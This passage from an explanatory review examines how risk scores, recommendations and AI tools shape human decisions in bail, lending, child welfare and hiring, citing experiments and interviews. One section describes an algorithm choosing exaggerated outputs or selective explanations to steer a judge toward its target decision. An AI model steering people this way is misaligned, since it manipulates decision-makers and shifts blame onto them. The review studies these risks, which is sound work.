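Hiding the output cannot show why decisions changed. If a case manager faces discipline for departing from a forecast, hiding the forecast removes both the information and the pressure to comply. To separate these two influences, an employer would have to show the forecast to all case managers and suspend the threat of discipline for a random half. If decisions differ between the halves, the threat is constraining the case managers. Any effect the forecast still has without the threat is more likely to come through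 their judgement.

*Altering* the output measures the output effect itself, because reviewers see a favourable output in some cases and an unfavourable one in similar cases. An insurer cannot ethically invent a forecast for a real patient, so researchers usually need mock cases or old files, and reviewers may take less care when their decisions have no consequences. When two equally defensible versions of a model disagree about someone, the organisation can choose at random which version's output to show, which is more realistic and deceives no one. But this measures the effect only for people the versions disagree about, who are unlikely to be typical. If the alteration is large, such as a very high risk score for an obviously safe applicant, reviewers may stop trusting the tool, and the experiment will then underestimate its usual influence.

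If an organisation refuses to run an experiment, researchers may be able to approximate one by comparing people just above and just below its cut-off. Suppose a lender's cut-off is a credit score of 620, and it approves 75% of applicants who score from 620 to 624 but only 30% of those who score from 615 to 619. The two groups are nearly equally likely to repay, so most of the 45-point gap must come from the cut-off. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, and Bo Cowgill used it in 2018 to study how an algorithm affected judges' discretion.

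The comparison fails if staff can help favoured applicants reach the cut-off before entering their data. It also doesn't measure the score's effect on decisions about people far from the cut-off. Approvals could jump because officers found the score persuasive or because they had orders to reject everyone below 620. To tell which, one has to read the lender's rules and ask what happens to officers who break them.

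Researchers can also record people discussing a case. Recordings capture the order in which people consider the facts and the reasons they give each other, neither of which appears in a table of decisions. Recordings cannot show what the group would have decided without the output, or an influence that nobody mentioned, so they work best alongside an experiment.

### Justified reliance or deference

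None of these designs shows by itself whether people were right to follow the output. One test is whether they follow it less often when it is wrong. For example, if reviewers follow 90% of the outputs that turn out to be right and 85% of those that turn out to be wrong, they are barely telling good outputs from bad ones. If they instead follow only 40% of the wrong outputs, they must be using other evidence.

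The cases that mislead a tool may be hard for people too, so it also helps to know how reviewers decide when they cannot see the output. Suppose that without it they would make the tool's mistake in 55% of the 150 cases it gets wrong, and decide correctly in 80% of the 850 it gets right. With the output, those figures rise to 85% and 90%, so reviewers make 45 more errors in the first group and 85 fewer in the second. The tool has made them more accurate overall, but they also defer to it when it is wrong. A patient harmed by one of the 45 additional errors has a legitimate complaint even though average accuracy has improved.

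Evidence is mixed on how well experts resist incorrect predictions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) cites one study in which experts overrode some incorrect predictions and another in which such predictions made experts' judgements worse.

The test also requires someone to know which outputs were wrong. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a prison sentence has no correct length. In such cases, researchers can plant an error that a careful reader would notice, such as using the wrong age in a mock patient's forecast. Asking reviewers how accurate the outputs were is a poor substitute. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw, and more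 confident participants made worse predictions.

### How a score changes the importance of risk

Decisions about bail or loans depend on more than risk. A court must also consider a defendant's liberty, and a government that lends to poor homeowners expects some of them to default. Defenders of risk scores generally assume that a score improves the official's estimate of risk and leaves the official to weigh risk against other aims. If that is right, the score supplements the decision. Two earlier experiments on sentencing, with 83 law students and 340 judges, found that scores changed decisions. Neither could show whether participants had revised their estimates of the risk or given the same risk more weight.

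Green and Chen designed their 2021 experiment to separate them. They recruited laypeople through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 2,140 who passed attention and comprehension checks. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans. For each task, the researchers used real records to build a risk model about as accurate as those in use. Participants saw risk scores from 0% to 100%, without a recommendation.

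Within each task, half of the participants saw the scores and half did not. A quarter of each half estimated the risk for 40 people, and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people. Green and Chen did not ask anyone to do both, because asking about risk would have drawn attention to it even among those who saw no score. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as their measure of the risk that decision-makers perceived, and calculated it separately for participants who saw the score and those who did not.

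They then fitted an equation for the chance of a negative decision, meaning detention or refusal:

log odds of a negative decision = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown

Here *risk* is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and *shown* is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 if they did not. If the score only improves people's estimates, c and d should both be zero, since two people who perceive the same risk will decide alike whether or not they saw a score. A positive c means the score makes people more cautious in general, and a positive d means it makes their decisions depend more steeply on risk.

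In the loan task, c was 0.74 and d was too small to distinguish from zero. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the fitted log odds of refusal were −4.15 + 0.60 × 3 = −2.35 without the score, which is an 8.7% chance. With the score they were −1.46, or 18.8%. In the detention task, d was positive. Each additional ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The score lowered the probability of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 percentage points at 60%.

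These changes offset much of the benefit of better estimates. The scores made people's predictions more accurate in both tasks, and in the loan task they lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Refusals should have fallen too, but they stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. Green and Chen simulated a score that improved the estimates and changed nothing else. The refusal rate would have been 14.9%, against 23.2% with both effects, so they attribute the difference of 8.3 percentage points to greater caution. For the detention task, the same method gave a gap between Black and white detention rates of 5.6 points without the change in weight and 7.5 points with it, though the change also lowered detention for both groups.

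An interview would not have revealed this. Risk became more important in the decisions of participants who had seen a score, but they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than participants who had not seen one.

This is the best direct evidence so far that outputs co-determine decisions when every outcome remains open, but it has weaknesses. Green and Chen acknowledge that laypeople in an online task may behave differently from judges or loan officers. Their method also assumes that the people who made decisions perceived the same risks as the people who made predictions. Only the predictors could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had more reason to study the score. If the decision-makers studied it less, their perceived risk would have fallen less than the equation assumes, and the equation would overstate their caution. They did not ignore the score altogether, because refusals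 tended to fall most for applicants whose estimated risk fell most. The bonus could still explain part of the loan result, and a replication that also rewarded careful decisions would help to settle this.

### Caseworkers who saw the score last

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines professionals making real decisions. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers discuss reports of child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. The county had introduced a tool that uses 460 facts from welfare records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, while those who scored 20 had a 35% chance.

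The county randomly chose which teams could see the scores and videotaped their meetings. The researchers analysed transcripts covering 207 reports. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report. They first reviewed the family's history, then read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access were supposed to open the score only after this first assessment and then consider it in the final decision.

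In most cases, the score made no visible difference. When it agreed with the team's view, someone would remark that it made sense and the team would move on. Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful; one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage chance of removal for each score, so a team could have agreed on a risk threshold for investigating, but the researchers never saw one do this.

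When a score contradicted the team, the caseworkers usually found reasons to dismiss it. They argued that the tool relied too heavily on a family's past, gave too much importance to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context such as whether a social worker was already helping the family. Some of these objections were sound, since the model did leave out the contents of the new report. Others were guesses by people who knew little about how the tool worked. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone criticised a score that supported the team's decision.

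The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered some ambiguous injuries after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, one caseworker felt uncomfortable with this, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. On another occasion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision "because of the score". This suggests that people can feel pressure from a score they do not believe, although there was little other sign of this in the meetings.

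Eiermann and colleagues also tested for a statistical relationship between the scores and the decisions and found none (the coefficient was −0.02 per point of the score, with a standard error of 0.04). But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong relationship. The 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06, so the odds of an investigation could triple or fall by more than four-fifths across the 19 points between the lowest and highest scores. Even a correlation would not have proved influence, since caseworkers and the tool might respond to the same facts. The larger trial from which the recordings came provides better evidence because teams were randomly assigned. In that trial, caseworkers who could see the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones.

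The transcripts may not capture all of the score's influence. The caseworkers knew that researchers were watching. They also liked to guess the score before opening it, so their guesses could have affected the discussion while the score was still hidden. The study covers only one county, soon after it adopted the tool. According to the paper, more experience, heavier workloads or a policy of deferring to the score could change the result.

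The caseworkers seem much less open to influence than Green and Chen's participants, but the two studies differ in several ways, any of which could explain the results. The caseworkers were trained, worked in groups, discussed real children and formed a view before they saw a score. Green and Chen's participants were laypeople who worked alone and saw the score together with the facts of the case. An employer could cheaply test whether this order matters by randomly choosing when its reviewers see the output.

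### Outputs chosen to steer the person

All these designs assume that the tool reports its best estimate. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) considers what would happen if the tool's designers chose the output for its effect on the person. In the paper's model, an algorithm has access to the ideal decision for each case, and a human judge has the final say. The judge follows some rule for turning the recommendation and their own observations of the case into a decision. If the algorithm also has access to this rule, it can select the recommendation that will lead the judge to a target decision.

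In their loan example, an applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, but the manager underrates high probabilities by taking the square root of the odds. The true odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which he treats as 2, so he acts as if the chance were 2/3, or about 0.67. To make him act on 0.8, the algorithm has to present odds of 16, because the square root of 16 is 4. It reports a chance of 16/17, or about 0.94.

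The same method can offset a prejudice. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women, and the ideal decision for both a male and a female defendant is 0.4, where higher is more favourable. The algorithm recommends 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman, and the judge decides on 0.4 for both.

Xu and Dean prove that the algorithm has full control when, for every case, some recommendation would lead the decision-maker to the ideal decision. It loses full control if, for example, no recommendation would persuade a manager to rate a certain group of applicants above 0.7, but the ideal rating for some of them is 0.8.

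If the general form of the judge's rule is known, past decisions can be enough to learn the rule without an experiment, even if they come from a period when the algorithm was truthful. The main requirement is that some applicants looked the same to the judge but received different recommendations. This happens naturally when the algorithm uses facts that the judge does not.

A judge who recognises the exaggeration can correct for it. If the manager works out that 0.94 stands for 0.8, for example, the algorithm then has to exaggerate more. Xu and Dean show that when the algorithm and the judge have different objectives and each accounts for the other's response, precise recommendations cannot last. The algorithm can only indicate that a case falls within some range, and its recommendation becomes less informative the more the objectives differ. At the extreme, the algorithm gives the same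 recommendation for everyone, and the judge learns nothing from it.

The model makes the strong assumptions that its algorithm identifies the ideal decision without error and that its judge has no information the algorithm lacks. Emergency doctors and child welfare caseworkers clearly have such information. Xu and Dean present their results as limits on what steering could achieve and do not claim that any lender or court steers decisions this way. They worry about "accountability laundering", in which a tool's designers get the decisions they want while the person who signs off on them takes the blame.

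Steering would also make the agreement rate useless as a measure of the output's effect. The loan manager sees 0.94 and acts on 0.8, so his file shows him departing from the output even though he made the decision the algorithm was designed to produce. An investigator could detect this by comparing outputs with actual repayments. If only 80% of the applicants reported as having a 94% chance of repaying do repay, either the model is inaccurate or someone has adjusted the figure. The vendor's record of the original estimate would show which.

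Selective explanations are harder to detect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes experiments in which an algorithm chose which of a language model's comments to show people who were judging an AI's prediction. It mostly selected supporting comments to make people rely on the prediction and contradictory ones to make them doubt it. When the gowas to have people accept that someone earned more than $50,000 a year, its top choices were comments that this was more likely for professionals, men and private-sector workers. Each comment may be true, so checking them one by one would not expose the steering. An investigator would need to see the comments that the algorithm left out.

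## Hiring: which applicants and facts reach the recruiter

Before a recruiter compares applicants, software may have rejected some of them and written much of what the recruiter knows about the rest. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) divide recruitment into five stages: designing the job, finding candidates, screening them, interviewing them and making an offer. They looked up the features of common hiring products and found AI in every stage except the offer.

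Between September and December 2025, they also interviewed 22 recruiters in the US about generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request). Most felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One director of recruitment said his organisation did not use AI to make "real decisions in hiring", but he also described how AI produced most of the material those decisions were based on.

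### The job description and the search

An employer first has to decide what the job requires. The director has Google's Gemini transcribe his conversations with hiring managers, pick out themes, and draft the interview questions and the rubric, which lists the qualities that interviewers score. He said his team didn't have to do much after that. Another recruiter's software looks for patterns among the people his company has talked to and generates an ideal profile, a job description and an interview plan. These documents determine who will look qualified later, though nobody has lost a chance at the job at this stage.

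The director also described a case in which his team used a generated rubric without checking it and ranked candidates inappropriately, because item seven should not have been there. Afterwards the team asked him whether they should have questioned the candidates about that item. People write bad rubrics too, but they have to think of each item themselves, whereas nobody on this team had chosen item seven.

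The wording of a job description also matters. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) invented candidates for ten jobs and described some of them in less common terms, such as "production worker" for a factory operative. Raters who could not see names, employers or schools gave these candidates an average of 3.04 out of 5, against 3.28 for others designed to be equally qualified. Human readers evidently mark people down for unfamiliar wording, and a keyword search may not find those people.

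Recruiters also search databases for people who have not applied. This kind of search was the most common AI feature in the products that Surati and colleagues examined, although it existed before ChatGPT. People the search misses are harder to trace than rejected applicants because they left no application.

NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a comparison of three ways to find candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched by hand produced lists that were fairer between men and women than those from automatic matching, and more deliberation made their lists fairer still. Combining the two methods produced the fairest lists. The comparison does not cover who was hired, but it suggests that software can add people a recruiter would have missed as well as leave people out.

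### Screening one average position

Software removes people most directly during screening. Bommasani and colleagues studied records from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics turns each person's play into measurements, which the model for the position converts into a score between 0 and 1. With the cut-off at 0.5, 41.8% of applications got the "do not recommend" label.

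For a position with an average of 2,404 applications, this means about 1,005 get the unfavourable label and 1,399 remain. A person who spent one minute on each of the 2,404 would need about 40 hours, or a full working week. Reviewing only the 1,005 at that pace would take just under 17 hours. At six seconds each, the average in The Ladders' eye-tracking study of recruiters, someone could glance through them in an hour and 40 minutes.

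Reviewing every application for a single position is feasible but expensive, although Bommasani and colleagues say that people cannot feasibly review them all. The employers in the data had an average of 11 positions each, so one recruiter spending a minute on each application would need about 11 weeks to read everything. An employer may therefore be right that its recruiters are free to open any file, even if it gives them no time to do so. The number of hours it sets aside for applicants the software did not recommend would be more informative than whether recruiters are allowed to open their files.

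The recruiter still has to choose among the other 1,399, far too many to interview. Some clients see finer grades, such as "highly recommend" or a five-tier scale, so the software may influence this choice too, but the records do not show how recruiters chose.

They also do not show what happened to the applicants with the unfavourable label. The researchers count these applicants as rejected, partly because of a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture. This assumption does not have to hold for everyone. If recruiters properly read a tenth of the unfavourable applications, the share that the software removed would fall only from 41.8% to 37.6%. The finding would be seriously weakened if recruiters routinely read half of them.

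Evidence from Britain suggests that many employers do not meaningfully review automated hiring decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that they used automation most often to filter candidates at an early stage. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them probably relied on decisions without meaningful human involvement, which affects the legal safeguards they owe applicants. The law firm Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* adds that many employers believed AI was only supporting human decisions, when in practice people did very little, particularly in shortlisting. For example, a hiring manager who simply picks the applicants with the highest scores contributes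 no assessment of their own.

The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so it can conclude what is likely but cannot estimate a rate for all employers. Its conclusion does make Bommasani and colleagues' assumption more believable. Applicants may also have no way to tell what has happened to them. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, from the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes employers whose algorithms reject candidates at the testing stage but who still invite them to record a video interview.

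Several recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed said filtering had become more necessary because applicants now use AI to apply for jobs in bulk, including jobs they are plainly unsuited to. One trusted her filter enough that she felt no need to double-check whom it removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" send on the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved.

Applications have also become less informative. Recruiters said they had grown suspicious of résumés that match the job description too well, since applicants can have ChatGPT tailor them. One said that colleagues at recruitment agencies use AI to improve candidates' résumés before sending them to an employer, and that the candidates then make a different impression at interview. Hiring managers who receive these résumés may be judging text written by AI rather than by the candidate or the recruiter.

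### Who is missing from the recommended list

A recruiter who sees only the recommended applicants cannot easily notice a pattern in who was left out. US regulators may investigate a hiring procedure when it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group selected at the highest rate and the difference is statistically significant. When all the pymetrics positions were pooled, the models passed this test for every racial group. They recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants.

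Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because a person applies for a particular job. Among the positions with enough data, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants, although pymetrics tries to remove such differences from every model. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed. If the models for the failing positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

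About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. They expect the true numbers to be higher. They could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, or whether recruiters working without a model would have done better.

### Rejection by the same vendor again and again

An unlucky rejection does less damage if the next employer assesses the applicant independently. Solove and Matsumi relied on this when they argued that inconsistency among people can limit the harm from prejudice. Pymetrics weakens that protection because it keeps each applicant's game results and reuses them for any other pymetrics position within 330 days. Other employers may therefore judge someone on results from a day when they were tired or distracted.

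Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models used for positions at more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers. Very few people applied to two positions that used the same model, but anyone who did would get the same score for both. More often, employers used different models that gave similar weight to the same results.

Ten percent of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions (roughly 3,600 people) got the unfavourable label every time. The share fell to 4% (about 21 people) among those who applied to exactly ten, but that group had only 522 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one position, so neither figure covers them.

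Some people would be unlucky every time even if the recommendations had nothing to do with each other. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if each position kept its own rejection rate but made its decisions independently. For a person who applies to k positions with rejection rates r₁ to rₖ, the chance of rejection from all of them is then

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the chance of being rejected every time would be 0.418⁴, or 3.1%, for four applications and about one in 6,000 for ten. Real rejection rates vary by position. Using the actual rates, the researchers found more repeated rejection than independence predicts at every number of applications, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

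Bommasani and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani's team treated fictional applicants with the same name and personal characteristics as one person. Of the 318 who applied to four jobs, 28.9% heard back from none, close to the 33.3% expected if the outcomes were independent. Over the whole dataset, the team found no significant departure from independence. They suggest that the extra repeated rejection at pymetrics may be distinctive to having one vendor assess everyone.

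Differences between the two groups of applicants weaken this comparison. Kline and his colleagues designed their applications to be about equally attractive to employers, so none was a poor candidate everywhere, whereas real applicants vary a great deal. Ten human recruiters who had never met or shared any software would still tend to reject the same weak candidates, which would also produce more repeated rejection than independence predicts. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality. The data therefore show that a person's results at different employers are correlated, but not how much of the correlation comes from the vendor and how much from the person.

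Retesting could help separate the two. If many people who were rejected everywhere they applied scored much higher when they replayed the games after 330 days, their first scores would have been a poor reason for several employers to turn them down. If their scores barely changed, bad luck on the day would be a less likely explanation, although the games might still be measuring the wrong things.

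The researchers tested whether any applicant was rejected by every model, and so in effect blacklisted. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models and got results for 939 people. At least 52 of the models, or about 11%, would have recommended each of them.

Nobody applies for every kind of job, so in a more realistic simulation the researchers considered only models that shared at least one applicant with a model that had actually assessed the person. This left an average of 145 models per person. When the researchers drew from these at random, people had to apply to 25 positions before the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent. Since 0.1% of 939 people is about one person, 25 is a rough figure. In reality, people made an average of 1.24 applications through pymetrics, and only 19 people in the whole dataset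 made 20 or more. They could also apply to employers that did not use pymetrics, but the records do not cover those applications.

### How far down the list people look

A low-ranked applicant's chance of being chosen depends partly on whether anyone looks that far down the list. In the main experiment by Fabris and colleagues, 142 people recruited online chose one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. Participants made 18% of their choices from the bottom half of the list when the candidates varied widely in suitability, and 31% when the candidates were more alike.

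If position on the list and suitability made no difference, the figure would be 50%. The ranking can't be blamed for the whole gap, because the lists generally put more suitable people higher, and choosing them may have been good judgement. The researchers got clearer evidence by varying the screen and the order without changing the candidates. When the screen showed full details for everyone, 27% of choices came from the bottom half. This fell to 22% when participants had to click a button to see the details.

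The order of the list also affected who made the shortlist, even though the candidates' qualifications stayed the same. When the researchers moved European candidates up the list, non-European candidates were 22% less likely than Europeans to be shortlisted. When they moved non-European candidates up instead, the two groups were shortlisted at about the same rate. Telling participants that an AI had selected the list made no significant difference, though a visible recommendation on each candidate might.

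The participants were not recruiters at work. Earlier research that Fabris and colleagues cite found that professional recruiters look further down a list than ordinary search engine users do, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect of position on them. But it may also understate the effect because its list was short. A participant could read all 20 candidates in a few minutes, while the bottom half of an average pymetrics list would begin after about 1,200 names. The experiment also recorded whom people chose, not whose files they opened. Direct evidence on how often working recruiters open the files of low-ranked applicants is still missing, although employers' applicant-tracking software could probably supply it.

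### The interview and the offer

The interview stage has the most features that depend on generative AI. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he records his interviews, has a chatbot summarise the candidate's answers and passes the summary to the hiring manager. He said people very rarely go back to the full transcript. Another recruiter tells her software what to summarise and copies the result into the candidate's scorecard. Some products offer automated interviews and interview scores, but none of the 22 recruiters mentioned using them.

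A summary removes no one from the process, so the hiring manager can still choose any of the remaining candidates. But if it omits, say, that a candidate once led a team through a difficult merger, the manager will compare the candidates without taking that into account. Recruiters' handwritten notes also omit things, and without a recording nobody could check them. Software could therefore leave the manager better informed than before, provided someone reads the transcript when a decision is close.

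A person then makes the offer, so employers can truthfully say that a human chose the new employee. But for the average pymetrics position, about a thousand applicants had already been screened out before that choice. The offer doesn't show whether any of them would have been a better choice.

### What recruiters' own accounts can establish

Surati and colleagues conclude that generative AI has become an "invisible architect" of hiring because it prepares the criteria and information that recruiters rely on. Their interviews support the claim that AI prepares this material better than the claim that it has become the architect of hiring. Several recruiters at different organisations said they hardly checked the questions, rubrics and summaries it generated. They had little reason to make this up, since it does not flatter them. Their statements about being in control are weaker evidence,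 because people are often poor judges of what influenced them.

Calling the software an architect implies that it changes who gets hired. The researchers did not compare the generated rubrics with ones the recruiters would have written themselves, or the summaries with the recordings. Gemini may write much the same rubric as a recruiter would, only faster. An employer could test the effect of summaries by giving some hiring managers an interview summary and others the full transcript, then comparing their ratings of the same candidate.

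The interviews cannot show how common these practices are either. The researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, of whom 19 took part, and found the other three participants through acquaintances and referrals. They accepted only people who had used generative AI in hiring. Participants had to describe past hires from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy.

What the recruiters said about control also makes some sense. The one who sent on 15% of applicants almost blindly still felt in charge because she was responsible for the result and the software followed her instructions. If she set the criteria, the policy is hers, just as it would be if she had given them to an assistant. But she can't know whether the software applied her criteria properly to the other 85% unless she looks at some of those applicants.

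One account describes a hire that probably would not have happened without ChatGPT. A chief executive was against hiring an applicant who already knew a member of her team. ChatGPT then shortlisted the applicant, the applicant did well in a take-home assessment, and the chief executive hired her. This is one person's memory of one hire, and the assessment may have mattered more than the shortlist. If the chief executive remembers this correctly, though, ChatGPT kept an applicant in consideration whom she had been about to reject.

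## Hiring: how far people follow recommendations

The applicants a recruiter sees may come with a software recommendation. The recruiter can still choose any of them, so the software can affect the choice at this stage only by influencing the recruiter's judgement. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how strong this influence can be by writing their own recommendations, which favoured one race.

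### Five résumés and three picks

They recruited 575 people in the US through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and asked each to make four hiring decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The résumés signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage associations. The fifth résumé was for a different kind of job, so anyone who picked that candidate was probably not paying attention.

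The researchers wanted the four main candidates to be equally good. ChatGPT wrote eight work histories for each job, 40 people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings. The jobs were either high-paying, such as sales engineer, or low-paying, such as usher.

Participants made the first decision without recommendations and the other three with them, in random order. In one of the three, the supposed AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate. In another, it recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other, which Wilson and colleagues call severe bias. The remaining decision had moderate bias. To set its level, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés, then either copied or reversed the models' average racial preference. For the well-paid jobs, this meant favouring white candidates about 74% of the time, or 26% when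 reversed.

The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 decisions because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 from an early batch in which they had set some recommendations wrongly. This left 1,526 decisions by 528 people. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked two white candidates and one other, rather than one white candidate and two others.

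| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% | 14% |

For the well-paid jobs, reversing the severe bias changed the chance of a mostly white selection by 81 percentage points. When the bias was moderate, participants reproduced the racial balance of the recommendations almost exactly.

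Participants always made their decisions without recommendations first, so practice or tiredness could distort any comparison with those decisions. Comparing the biased recommendations with the neutral ones avoids this problem, because participants saw both kinds in random order. For the well-paid jobs, this comparison gives nearly the same results, except that the drop under moderate bias against white candidates falls just short of statistical significance.

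### What the 90% figure means for one candidate

With four good candidates and three places, each participant in effect chose one person to leave out, and nobody could pick equal numbers from each race. A slight preference was therefore enough to produce a majority. If P is the chance of a mostly white selection, the average white candidate's chance of an interview is

P + (1 − P) / 2

because both white candidates get a place in a mostly white selection and only one of them does otherwise. For the well-paid jobs, this comes to 75% without recommendations, 95% under severe bias for white candidates and 55% under severe bias against them. The output effect for a single candidate is about 41 percentage points, half the change in the majority. That is still a large effect for a recommendation that says nothing about the candidate's ability.

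The task also made the recommendations easy to follow. Participants who saw no difference between four good candidates still had to drop one, and the lack of a recommendation was as good a reason as any other. Following the advice could make the selection less fair but not less competent. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would pass over a clearly better applicant because the software recommended someone else.

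The participants were also not professional recruiters. Many had a little experience of hiring or managing people, and those with more experience did not decide noticeably differently. But everyone was paid a flat $8.65, and no one had to work with the people they chose. Each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations. A recruiter who used such a tool for months would have a better chance of noticing the bias, and Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they had noticed it.

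### Doubting the advice and following it anyway

After participants made their decisions, Wilson and colleagues asked them how good the recommendations were and how much they had mattered. Even among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias in them against white candidates for the well-paid jobs reduced the chance of a mostly white selection by about 45 percentage points compared with no recommendations.

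Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias still changed choices by an average of 49 points when it contradicted common stereotypes. The change was only 4 points when the bias matched them, with white candidates recommended for the well-paid jobs and the others for the badly paid ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to recognise and resist. This analysis was exploratory, and because participants gave their opinions last, their choices may have influenced their opinions of the advice. The result is still a good reason not to treat a recruiter's low opinion of a tool as evidence that it has no influence.

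The researchers also had some participants take an implicit association test before the hiring task and others take it afterwards. The test, which employers often use in bias training, times how quickly people sort words and pictures to detect unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Among participants who took the test first, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for the well-paid jobs was about 13% higher.

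This is weaker evidence for training than it may seem. The effect of task order differed significantly between well-paid and badly paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's test scores did not help predict their choices, so simply thinking about race beforehand may have made the difference. Above all, the result concerns which candidates people preferred for which jobs, and Wilson and colleagues do not report significant evidence that taking the test made people follow the recommendations less.

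### When the recommendation is wrong

To find out whether people follow advice that makes their choices worse, researchers need a task with a right answer. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, asked online workers to pick the four people with a given occupation from eight short biographies. The other four people had a similar occupation, so participants might have to tell attorneys from paralegals, or surgeons from other physicians. Some participants had no help. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model based on which words appear in a biography, or a program that picked at random. The screen looked the same for all three.

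Random recommendations changed many decisions but had little effect on average accuracy, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Participants looking for attorneys classified 60% of the biographies correctly without help and 57% with random recommendations. They followed 62% of the wrong recommendations, whereas people without help got only 40% of the biographies wrong. For average accuracy to fall only to 57%, they must have classified about 75% of the biographies correctly when the recommendation was right.

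Across the six occupations, participants without help were right 52% to 61% of the time, while the two real models were right 78% to 89% of the time. Participants who saw the neural network's recommendations were right 61% to 70% of the time, and those who saw the word-based model's, 66% to 75%. Both groups did better than people without help but worse than the models alone, so they must have rejected many correct recommendations. They also accepted many wrong ones, including 50% to 66% of the neural network's, depending on the occupation, and 70% to 81% of the word-based model's.

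This difference affected men and women unequally. In the surgeon task, participants without help correctly identified male surgeons 6 percentage points more often than female ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 16 points with the word-based model, matching the model's own gap, and was 3 points with the neural network. For paralegals, participants favoured women by 9 points without help, 15 with the word-based model and 3 with the neural network.

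Peng and colleagues suspect that people found the word-based model's choices easier to understand and so trusted them more. Alternatively, certain words may have misled the model and the participants in the same way. The researchers found that people without help agreed with each model about equally often. But this comparison covered all the biographies, and the second explanation concerns only those that the word-based model got wrong.

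These results make it less likely that people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed the recommendations merely to break ties, since Peng and colleagues' participants followed advice that led them to wrong answers. But those participants were not much better than chance at the task alone, so they had good reason to rely on a recommendation. A recruiter who knows a trade well may have less reason to do so.

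### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were real people who had already done a task for the researchers. In the hiring version, they had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The professionals chose between two applicants at a time, 12 times, and earned more if the person they hired had done more sums. In the lending version, their earnings depended on how much money the borrower had given back.

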